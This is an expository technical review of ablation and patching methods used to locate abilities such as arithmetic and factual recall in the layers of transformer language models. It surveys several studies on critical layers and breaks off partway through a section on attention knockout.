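# Mapping capabilities in language models by ablating their layers and internal directions

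## Layers, internal directions and what an ablation removes

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers disable part of a trained language model while it runs and then measure which of its abilities suffer. They repeat the experiment at one point in the network after another to try to map where the model does what. A language model works through its input in a fixed series of steps. Tasks such as recalling which city the Colosseum is in, adding two numbers or planning the end of a sentence may each happen at one particular step or be spread over most of them, and the map should show which.

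Researchers can also read a model's internal state without disturbing it. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the experimenters told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. They read the state at each depth with the J-lens, a tool that lists the words the state tends to make the model produce. They found *arithmetic* and *math* early on, *nine* later and *seven* later still. This shows that nine was present at a certain depth, but not that the model needed it there, because a network can hold information that no later computation uses. Researchers can test whether the model needed it by removing the information and checking whether the answer fails.

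### From tokens to a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the sequence. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

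Every layer has two parts. The first is the attention block, which consists of attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one. It multiplies the vectors at these positions by learned matrices and writes the weighted sum of the results at the current position. This is how information about *Colosseum* can reach the end of "The Colosseum is in". The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

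Both blocks add their output to the vector they found and leave the rest of it standing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around this fact, and the running vector at each position has since gone by the name of residual stream. If h₀ is the vector that enters a layer, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP block, then the vector that leaves the layer is

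h₁ = h₀ + a + m

which is the form that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each block reads it.) In many models the MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has written to it. In others, such as the Pythia family, the two blocks read the same vector side by side.

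After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The model predicts the next token using only the probabilities at the last position, which is also the only position from which attention can reach the whole input.

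Because every block adds its output to the stream, the vector at the read-out is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks at that position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the scores as a sum with one term per component. A component therefore affects the prediction directly, through its own term, and indirectly, because later components take its output as part of their input. The effect of an ablation includes both. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rescaling a component's term in the final sum, which leaves the stream unchanged, from ablating the component, which changes the stream and therefore the input of everything downstream.

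### Skipping, zeroing and replacing

The coarsest ablation skips a whole layer and passes its input vector unchanged to the next layer (h₁ = h₀). This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so skipping one leaves in place everything that earlier layers added.

A narrower ablation sets the output of one component to zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* does this with a gate that multiplies the output of each head or MLP block by a number ξ before it joins the stream. Setting ξ = 1 leaves the component on, and ξ = 0 switches it off. The learned weights don't change, so the same model can run intact on the next prompt. Switching off an attention block makes the layer compute h₁ = h₀ + m′ instead of h₀ + a + m. In models where the MLP block reads after the attention block, m′ can differ from m because the MLP block's input lacks a.

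Skipping a layer removes more of a model than zeroing one component within it. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) used both methods because the two models it studied had different layouts. It skipped entire layers in a Qwen model. In a Falcon model, whose layers run attention alongside a second type of component, it zeroed one of the two components. The paper therefore warns against comparing the size of the damage across the two models.

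Zero is an arbitrary value, though. A component may write roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers have adapted to its presence. Researchers therefore often replace the component's output with a typical one instead of zero. In mean ablation, they use its average output ā over a set of reference prompts, so that h₁ = h₀ + ā + m′. In resample ablation, they use its output on another prompt drawn from the set. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that these methods differ because mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects. For example, if a component writes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, mean ablation inserts 0, which the component never produces. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, and the experimenter averages the effect over many runs.

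*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant. If all the prompts are English sentences about landmarks, a component's average output can still indicate that the text is in English and about a landmark, and only the landmark's identity is lost. Zeroing the component removes all of this information.

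Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state what these methods have in common: the replacement value contains no information about the prompt at hand. They call this total ablation, in contrast to methods such as adding random noise, which leave part of the original signal in place. They also propose a replacement of their own, the constant that leaves the ablated model with the smallest possible loss. Their reasoning is that if two constants are equally uninformative and one does more harm, the extra harm cannot come from the missing information. (The choice of replacement value can in fact distort a map considerably.)

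### Removing content and inserting content

Patching changes a model's internal values much as ablation does, but its purpose is to trace particular information. An experimenter saves some internal values from a run on one prompt and writes them into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". The model represents that the sentence is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a fact about a location. Ablating a component can hurt the answer if the component handles any of these. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and the experimenter looks for a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead trace where the model represents the language.

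The line between ablation and patching is not sharp, because resample ablation also copies values from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as a form of patching, and Ferrando and colleagues avoid calling it ablation because the experimenter replaces the values rather than strictly removing them. A usable distinction is that in ablation the experimenter chooses the other prompt at random to destroy content, while in patching they choose it deliberately to insert particular content.

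The direction of the copying changes what the result can show. Copying values from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components the normal behaviour needs, as ablation does. To find which components are enough to restore the behaviour, values are copied from a normal run into an altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods can pick out different components. If the behaviour needs both A and B, removing A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back.

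### Removing one direction

Skipping, zeroing and replacing all act on a piece of machinery. Projection ablation acts on the content of the residual stream, whichever components wrote it. It rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions, so that the amount of a concept in a vector h is the length of h's shadow on a certain line. If v is a vector of length 1 along that line, the amount is the dot product h·v, and the ablation subtracts it:

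h′ = h − (h·v)v

A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Multiplying v by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08, 0), and subtracting this from h leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). The third number is unchanged because v's third number is 0. The dot product of the new vector with v is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so a later component that reads along v gets a value of 0.

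Setting the projection on v to zero is no less arbitrary than setting a component's output to zero. If the projection averages 1.0 across many prompts, mean ablation subtracts 2.6 × v and adds back 1.0 × v. Patching along the direction, using a formula from Ferrando and colleagues, subtracts this prompt's projection and adds the projection from another prompt, which the table assumes is 4.0.

| Operation on h = (3, 1, 2) | Formula | Result | Projection on v |
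|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
| Projection ablation | h − (h·v)v | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| Mean ablation along v | h − (h·v)v + 1.0v | (2.04, −0.28, 2) | 1.0 |
| Patching along v | h − (h·v)v + 4.0v | (3.84, 2.12, 2) | 4.0 |

Experimenters must also decide which layers to subtract the direction from. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to treat a direction found at one layer as a direction for the whole network, because all layers share one stream. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of directions for factual truth, takes the same view and removes each direction at every layer and token position, including the point between the attention block and the MLP block. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one layer, so it removes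 a direction fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer model from all 80 layers.

Removing the direction at every layer tests whether it matters at all, but doesn't show at what depth it matters. Mapping that requires removing the direction at one layer or in a band of neighbouring layers, and the rest of the network may then restore what was removed.

### The recipe for a depth map

Suppose the question is where a 32-layer model adds two-digit numbers. The experimenter first settles the target, say the MLP block, and then the depth, beginning with layer 1. Next come the token positions. One can ablate at every position or only at the last one, where the answer emerges, and the results may differ, because the model may have done part of the work at the positions of the two numbers. The model then answers a few hundred sums with that one block disabled. The experimenter records the score, switches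 the block back on, moves to layer 2 and carries on to layer 32. The map is the curve of lost performance against depth. In the notation of Li and Janson each point on it is

Δ = P(ablated model) − P(intact model)

where P is the chosen measure of performance. They measure P as a loss, so a large Δ means heavy damage. With accuracy the sign turns round.

Researchers often state a layer's depth as a percentage so that they can compare models with different numbers of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 50%. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, with depth on a scale from 0 to 100.

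Researchers can also measure an ablation's effect without a test that has right answers, by comparing the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this on ordinary text, skipping each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn. One of their scores was the share of positions at which both versions ranked the same token first. Another was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Because the divergence reflects any change in the output, relevant or not, it suits a question about general fluency better than one about addition.

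The choice of metric can change where an ability appears to be located. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a patching experiment on the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, using a prompt that asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the underlying scores (logits) rise only modestly. A map based on rank would therefore place the decisive step about two layers earlier than one based on probability. Accuracy has the same weakness as rank because it changes only when the correct answer gains or loses first place. A component that contributes a lot may therefore seem useless, while one that adds only the final increase may seem responsible for the whole effect. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong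 one, because each component adds to it more or less independently of the others.

### What to compare the damage with

Disabling any part of a network takes away some of its capacity, so some loss is likely even if the part has nothing to do with the task. A control ablation measures this loss by disabling random parts instead. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads selected for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on that set by 40.6%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, so the selected heads plainly matter. The difference was much smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). The experimenters selected the top 1% of units for each of a range of grammatical phenomena and replaced their activations with an average, which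 lowered accuracy by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so the selection explains about two points of the drop. Without the control, the whole drop would look like a modest success in finding the units for grammar.

A control ablation should resemble the targeted ablation in everything except its relevance to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) choose control components at random from the rest of the model, matching the number of components and the mix of heads and MLP blocks in the targeted ablation. They then subtract the accuracy under the targeted ablation from the accuracy under the control, and divide by the accuracy of the intact model. If a model scores 80% intact, 72% under the control and 40% under the targeted ablation, the result is (72 − 40) / 80 = 0.4.

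The usual control for removing a direction is to remove a random one instead. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this and found that it changed the text of 42 out of 50 answers in one run and 44 out of 50 in another, but the answers still tended to derail, which was the behaviour under study. Removing the fitted direction left 9 derailed answers in the first run and 5 in the second. The changed texts show that the control had an effect, but not that it removed as much as ablating the fitted direction did. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, while a direction chosen because the model uses it may hold far more (in the three-number example, it held 6.76 out of 14, nearly half). A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction on which the vectors have projections of similar size.

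Even a well-matched random control can show only that a set of components matters for addition, and the same set may matter for every other task. Li and Subramani therefore disabled the components selected for one task and tested the model on another. With one selection method, performance on a task fell on average only 0.7 percentage points more when its own components were removed than when another task's were. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. These components had passed the random control on most tasks, so importance and specificity need separate tests. The best result from testing across tasks is a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms addition and spares recall while a second does the reverse.

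The last comparison is with guessing, which scores about 25% on questions with four options. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy on one task from 90% to 60% and on another from 35% to 25%. The first loss is three times as large in percentage points, but as shares of intact accuracy the two are close, at 33% and 29%. Dividing each loss by the distance between intact accuracy and chance gives 46% and 100%. This describes the damage better, because the model has lost all of its advantage over chance on the second task, though the second figure will be noisy because it rests on a margin of ten points. Li and Subramani had this problem with OLMo-2-1B, a small model for which they had checkpoints from throughout training. It scored around chance for most of that time, and they found the effect of their ablations hard to interpret. Tasks that require a free answer cause less trouble. On GSM8K, the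 model has to produce a number, so guessing scores close to zero and almost all of the intact score is above chance.

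## Removing whole layers

When researchers skip a language model's layers one at a time, they find that skipping a layer usually has little effect on most tests. However, the model can do almost nothing without a few layers at the very start. Some models also have one or two later layers without which they still write fluently and recall facts but make arithmetic mistakes.

### Early layers that every task needs

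In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) removed one attention block or one MLP block at a time (they call each block a layer) from models including Llama 3 8B. They then tested the models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions about science, everyday physics, short passages and ambiguous pronouns. Removing just one of the few early blocks they called cornerstone layers could reduce Llama 3 8B's accuracy to chance, while removing almost any other block had little effect. The cornerstone blocks in Llama 3 8B were both blocks of the first transformer layer and the MLP block of the second. In Llama 3 70B, they were both blocks of the first and the MLP block of the fourth.

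Removing blocks one by one cannot show how they work together, so Zhang and colleagues also estimated each block's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. It gives a block's average contribution to accuracy over all possible combinations of blocks. A model with 64 blocks has 2⁶⁴ combinations, too many to test, so they removed at most four blocks at once, and only neighbouring ones. They say this shortcut inflates the values but preserves their order. The top three blocks held 29.1% of the total value in the 8B model and 37.0% in the 70B model. If all blocks had contributed equally, three blocks would have held about 5% and 2%, respectively.

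When removing a layer makes every task fail, the arithmetic failures are not evidence that the layer has a specific role in arithmetic. A map of abilities should include such results only as a warning against that inference.

### Deep layers that look dispensable

Work on the other end of the network had a practical aim. Engineers remove layers for good, a procedure called layer pruning, to make a model smaller and faster, and they want to know how many it can spare. The best-known answer came from Gromov and colleagues in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). They removed half of a model's layers with no significant effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the same did not hold for mathematics, according to Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

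Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, examined how removing layers impairs mathematics. In one experiment, they removed 25% of the layers of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing those whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input. They then retrained the shortened model on answers the intact model had written. It recovered 90% of its original performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on four tests that require written output (GSM8K, two sets of programming tasks and a summarisation task).

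They also tested arithmetic on its own, with questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" whose answer is a single digit. They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model could not fail by making a mistake while writing out a solution. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Minitron is a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1-8B and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell from 58% in the original model to 13% after pruning, and the retraining did not restore it.

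Retraining on problems like those in the test helps more, but doesn't fully restore the scores. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of their pruned models on GSM8K's training problems, Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen 2.5-7B's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The deep layers are therefore needed to calculate an answer, even though they are redundant for picking an answer to a knowledge question. Finding out which of them the calculation depends on requires removing them one at a time.

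### Mathematics and recall, one layer at a time

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed whole layers to find out whether post-training changes which layers a model needs for mathematics. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32. For each, they compared the base model with three post-trained versions: one instruction-tuned, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training it to imitate that larger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

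In each of the eight models, the researchers disabled one layer at a time by setting all its weights to zero. They then tested the damaged model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the 500 problems of MATH500 (which cover seven branches of mathematics at five levels of difficulty) and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

In the Qwen models, accuracy on mathematics collapsed when layer 23 was removed and fell less when nearby layers were removed. In the Llama models, it fell mostly when layer 15 or 18 was removed. (Layer numbers in this section start from zero, as in the papers. Layer 23 of 28 lies at 86% of depth, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 lie at 50% and 59%.) Removing one of these critical layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60–80% from the baseline. On TriviaQA, the largest drop for any layer was 10–30%, and no layer stood out. That range presumably excludes the earliest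 layers, because removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the models unable to produce coherent text.

The same layers were critical before and after post-training, and for both easy and hard problems. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training fixes which layers mathematics depends on, and that later training refines how the model uses them. However, according to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), the distilled Qwen model in their study descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical sibling of the base model they compared it with. The match between the two models' critical layers therefore shows stability across the Qwen family, but it doesn't measure how distillation changes a model.

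The models with a missing layer still wrote fluently. One problem states that Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The correct answer is 5. The Qwen base model without layer 23 correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages a minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. It converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplied 120 by 4 to get 480, and then calculated 480/60 as 96 instead of 8. Both answers follow a sound plan and get some calculations right, so removing the layer made arithmetic unreliable but did not eliminate it.

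Shrestha and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, checked whether garbled text could explain such losses. They removed each layer in turn and measured how repetitive the output became. The text remained largely normal near the layers where Qwen and Llama lost their ability to do mathematics. With layer 24 removed, Mistral-7B still solved the problems but rambled on after finishing its answer. Repetitive output and failed calculation can therefore occur separately.

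### A clue from mutual information

Nepal and colleagues looked for something that might set the critical layers apart from their neighbours, and examined how the vectors at different token positions group together at each depth. They ran a prompt of 14 solved problems through a model, took the vectors that layer 0 had produced and sorted them into 50 clusters of similar vectors. They repeated the sorting at every later layer and compared each grouping D with the first grouping C by their normalized mutual information:

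NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

The entropy H(C) measures how uncertain one is about which cluster of C a randomly chosen token belongs to. The mutual information I(C, D) measures how much of this uncertainty is removed by learning the token's cluster in D. Suppose the first grouping of the tokens 7, 5, + and − puts the numbers in one cluster and the signs in another. If a later layer keeps that grouping, the score is 1. If it groups 7 with + and 5 with −, knowing a token's later cluster doesn't help predict its earlier one, and the score is 0.

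On the mathematical prompt, the score began high and fell steeply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, where the critical layers lie. On a prompt of 20 trivia questions with their answers, the score hardly fell at any depth. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that early layers group tokens by type, numbers with numbers and operators with operators, and that solving a problem requires a layer that relates tokens of different types.

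The match in depth is suggestive, but it spans six layers, so it cannot explain why one of them matters so much more than the other five. The contrast with trivia is even weaker evidence. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the trivia curve is flat because trivia questions contain fewer kinds of token. If so, the difference may come from the wording of the two prompts and have little to do with recall and reasoning. The prompts also included the answers, so the models were not solving problems when their vectors were compared. Nepal and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory.

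### Choosing an answer and writing one

A depth map also depends on how the experimenter scores the answers. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the experimenter usually uses log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The experimenter adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to each option's tokens and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. On GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution token by token, and each token becomes part of its input for the next.

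In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the layers of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B one at a time and scored MMLU in three ways. The first two used the log-likelihood of either the answer options or the text that continues the question, and with both, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. In the third, the model generated text until it reached an answer, and accuracy also dropped substantially when a middle or deep layer was missing.

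An example from Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, shows how one question can yield two verdicts. The question is "When were the Azores discovered?" and the intact model wrote "Around 1427". After pruning, the model wrote "the 15th century", which the experimenters marked wrong. Given a list of options, the same pruned model still picked the right one. The first token of the right answer had slipped to third place among all possible next tokens, which is too low for a model that always writes the top token but high enough to beat the other options on the list. (The example is a mild one, as 1427 does lie in the 15th century. The pruned model's answer was vaguer than the reference answer but not false.)

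In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues removed half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B and looked at the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by choosing an option and by writing the answer. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. Across all the languages, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 in such cases. When the experimenters sampled ten answers from the model's probabilities instead of taking the top token each time, the pruned model produced a correct answer at least once on 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% for the intact model. With the top token, pruning had lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points.

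This pruning thinned every layer, so it doesn't produce a depth map, but it suggests why the two scoring methods produce different ones. Under log-likelihood scoring, the right answer is compared with only a few listed alternatives. In generation, its first token must outscore the whole vocabulary, which is 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-8B. Removing a layer that adjusts the order of the leading candidates can therefore change the written answer without changing the choice from a list. Much of this adjusting happens in late layers. Csordás and colleagues applied the final read-out to the residual stream at each depth of Llama 3.1 70B, a technique called the logit lens, and found that the result starts to converge on the model's final prediction from about the middle of the network. All later layers depend on the output of the early ones, so removing an early layer can spoil even a choice among four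 options.

Song and colleagues attribute the drops in generation tests to the demands of multi-step reasoning and coherence over long text. The Azores question involves neither, so part of the difference may come from having to rank the right token first.

Their comparison of abilities has the same problem. They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. In one of the retrieval tests, Llama 3.1-8B had to find the value paired with a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by as much as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing a later one hardly changed it. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, removing an early layer lowered standard accuracy by up to 0.3. Both tests used log-likelihood scoring, whereas the evidence about reasoning came from solutions the model wrote to GSM8K problems, so the scoring method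 changed along with the ability being tested.

Results on mathematics problems give a rough idea of how much the scoring method could matter. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems scored by likelihood, removing any single layer lowered Llama 3.1-8B's standard accuracy by at most 0.06. On GSM8K, which uses written solutions, removing the most critical layers lowered its accuracy by 0.6 or more. The comparison is loose because the problems differ as well as the scoring, but a tenfold gap within one subject makes it hard to attribute the contrast between retrieval and reasoning to the abilities alone. However, the models in Nepal and colleagues' study also wrote out their answers to TriviaQA, and no deep layer stood out there. Writing an answer is therefore not enough to expose a critical layer, and the answer may also need to be long or involve calculation.

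### Where the maps agree and where they clash

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) adopted Nepal and colleagues' approach and skipped each layer of a vision-language model while it solved GSM8K and MATH500 problems, which contain no images. Skipping layers in the last third of the network did most of the damage. To find which layers the model uses for vision, they instead swapped the internal vectors of one image for those of a nearly identical one and noted at which depths the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mainly on the first third of the network, while reading text in images, counting and locating objects depended on the first two thirds.

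| Model | Test | Layers whose removal costs most | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 23 | 86% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 15 and 18 | 50% and 59% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 6, 23 and 35 | 19%, 67% and 100% | Song and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | Shallow and middle layers | First part to middle | Song and colleagues |
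| A vision-language model | GSM8K, MATH500 | Last third | 67–100% | Li and colleagues |

All the maps show that the damage to mathematics is uneven and that at least one layer well beyond the start is indispensable for it. Most also show that nothing works without the very first layers. Li and colleagues report that reasoning depends little on the early third of the layers as a whole, but a result for so wide a region can easily miss one or two vital layers.

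The position of the indispensable layer varies between models. It is near the end in Qwen 2.5-7B and near the middle in Llama 3.1-8B, so its depth in one model doesn't predict its depth in the other. Its relative depth also varies within the Qwen line. The table lists layer 23 for both Qwen models, but that layer is six sevenths of the way through Qwen 2.5-7B and two thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Qwen3-8B also has two other sensitive layers, including its last.

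Song and colleagues' accounts of Llama 3.1-8B are hard to reconcile. With eight worked examples in the prompt, they describe GSM8K as sensitive to middle and deep layers. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, they describe it as sensitive to shallow and middle layers and treat the deep ones as stabilisers. Only the middle layers appear in both accounts, and Nepal and colleagues also found their two critical layers there. The layers needed for retrieval differ between models too. Removing layer 8 or 10 also made the older LLaMA-1 7B worse at finding the value for a key, but not Llama 3.1-8B.

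The two groups also differ over distillation. Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in distilled models as in base models, while Song and colleagues argue that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Song and colleagues' distilled Llama was still vulnerable to the loss of early and middle layers, as the base model was. It did score higher overall and withstand the loss of a deep layer slightly better.

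The larger puzzle is how a late layer can be critical at all if models make as little use of their second half as Csordás and colleagues maintain. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems, they skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

change in layer l = ‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

Here hₗ is the vector entering layer l in the intact run, h̄ₗ is the same vector in the run with a skipped layer, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The result is 0 if the later layer adds exactly what it added in the intact run. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Layers in the second half still mattered for the token the model was about to predict, but they barely affected the computation at later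 token positions. When the experiment skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect beyond it, layers in the second half had almost no influence, apart from some at the very top.

Csordás and colleagues infer that the first half of the layers gathers information and builds on it, while the second half refines the current prediction. The models also did not use deeper layers more for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, a follow-up on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, also finds that models under-use their depth across several sizes and kinds of training, but it calls for better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

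The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed in design. Csordás and colleagues ran the same text through the intact and the altered model, so the altered model's mistakes never entered the text. Nepal and colleagues had the altered model generate its own text. If a late layer only refines the current prediction, and that prediction is a digit, removing the layer can produce a wrong digit, which the model then uses as input as if it were correct. The error can therefore affect later predictions through the generated text, even if removing the layer hardly affects them through the model's internal activations.

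### Whether arithmetic happens where accuracy falls most

This feedback through the written text makes it harder to infer that arithmetic happens at layer 23 from the fact that accuracy falls most when layer 23 is removed. Suppose a problem takes five calculations and the intact model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, it solves 0.99⁵, or 95%, of the problems. If removing a layer lowers the success rate per calculation to 80%, the model solves 0.80⁵, or 33%, so a loss of 19 points per calculation becomes a loss of 62 points on the test.

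A trivia answer is more like one step. If removing a layer also lowered the success rate for recalling a fact from 99% to 80%, accuracy on TriviaQA would fall by 19 points, which is within the range Nepal and colleagues observed. The contrast between drops of 60–80% and 10–30% could therefore arise even if a layer mattered equally for each calculation and each fact. Their scoring adds to the imbalance because a trivia answer counted as correct if the right name, or an accepted variant, appeared anywhere in the response, while a mathematical solution had to end in the right value. The models also chose tokens with some randomness, which gives a weakened calculation another chance to go wrong at every digit.

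But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also ran their test with one-digit answers on Llama with a single layer missing, using 200 sums. Accuracy and the probability of the correct digit both fell substantially when they removed a layer near the middle, at the same depths where GSM8K scores fell. An earlier mistake couldn't have caused these failures, because the model had written nothing yet. Llama's middle layers are therefore necessary for arithmetic itself. The experiment didn't include a matching test of recall with one-token answers, which would show whether these layers matter more for sums than for facts.

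Csordás and colleagues found evidence consistent with this location in the same model, Llama 3.1-8B. They replaced the vector at one token of an arithmetic question, at one layer, with an uninformative average. This changed the answer at layers up to about the middle of the network and made little difference at later ones, which indicates that the model has finished collecting the numbers by then. Layer 18 probably does more than carry the numbers to where the answer forms, because Nepal and colleagues found that almost all of the damage there came from the MLP block, which cannot move information between positions. The attention block also contributed at layer 15, so that layer may only be carrying the numbers.

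The case that Qwen's layer 23 handles arithmetic is weaker. When Shrestha and colleagues removed this layer and had the model write computer programs, errors in matching brackets rose sharply, and closing a bracket with the wrong symbol is not an arithmetic mistake. The layer may do something that arithmetic and bracket matching have in common, such as choosing one exact token when several similar ones are plausible, or it may do several unrelated things. Either way, "the arithmetic layer" would not be a good name for it.

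The other layers serve as a kind of control, since each removal is the same size. The sharp dips show that losing a layer doesn't always do this much harm, but they don't show that the critical layers are specific to mathematics. That would take a double dissociation, and Nepal and colleagues found no layer whose removal harmed recall but not mathematics. The same dips would appear if the mathematics test were more fragile overall.

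A layer may contribute to a task even if removing it lowers performance only slightly. Later components can sometimes compensate for the missing layer (self-repair), and a calculation shared by several layers may survive the loss of any one of them. A large drop may occur because later layers have adapted to the missing layer's output. On this evidence, some middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B are necessary for arithmetic, and layer 23 of Qwen 2.5-7B is necessary for at least two kinds of exact output. Determining what such a layer contributes requires removing less than the whole layer.

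## Blocking attention and MLP blocks during recall and arithmetic

Attention blocks move information between token positions. Researchers can separate their role from that of the MLP blocks by disabling one kind of block at a time at chosen positions. If preventing the end of the prompt from attending to a certain word in the middle layers makes the answer worse, the model must be retrieving information from that word in those layers. If zeroing the MLP blocks at that word's position in earlier layers also makes the answer worse, those blocks probably formed the information before it moved.

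### Cutting a connection between two positions

An attention head computes a raw score for every position it can attend to, then applies softmax to the scores to get its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention knockout, which sets the raw score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity so that the weight becomes zero.

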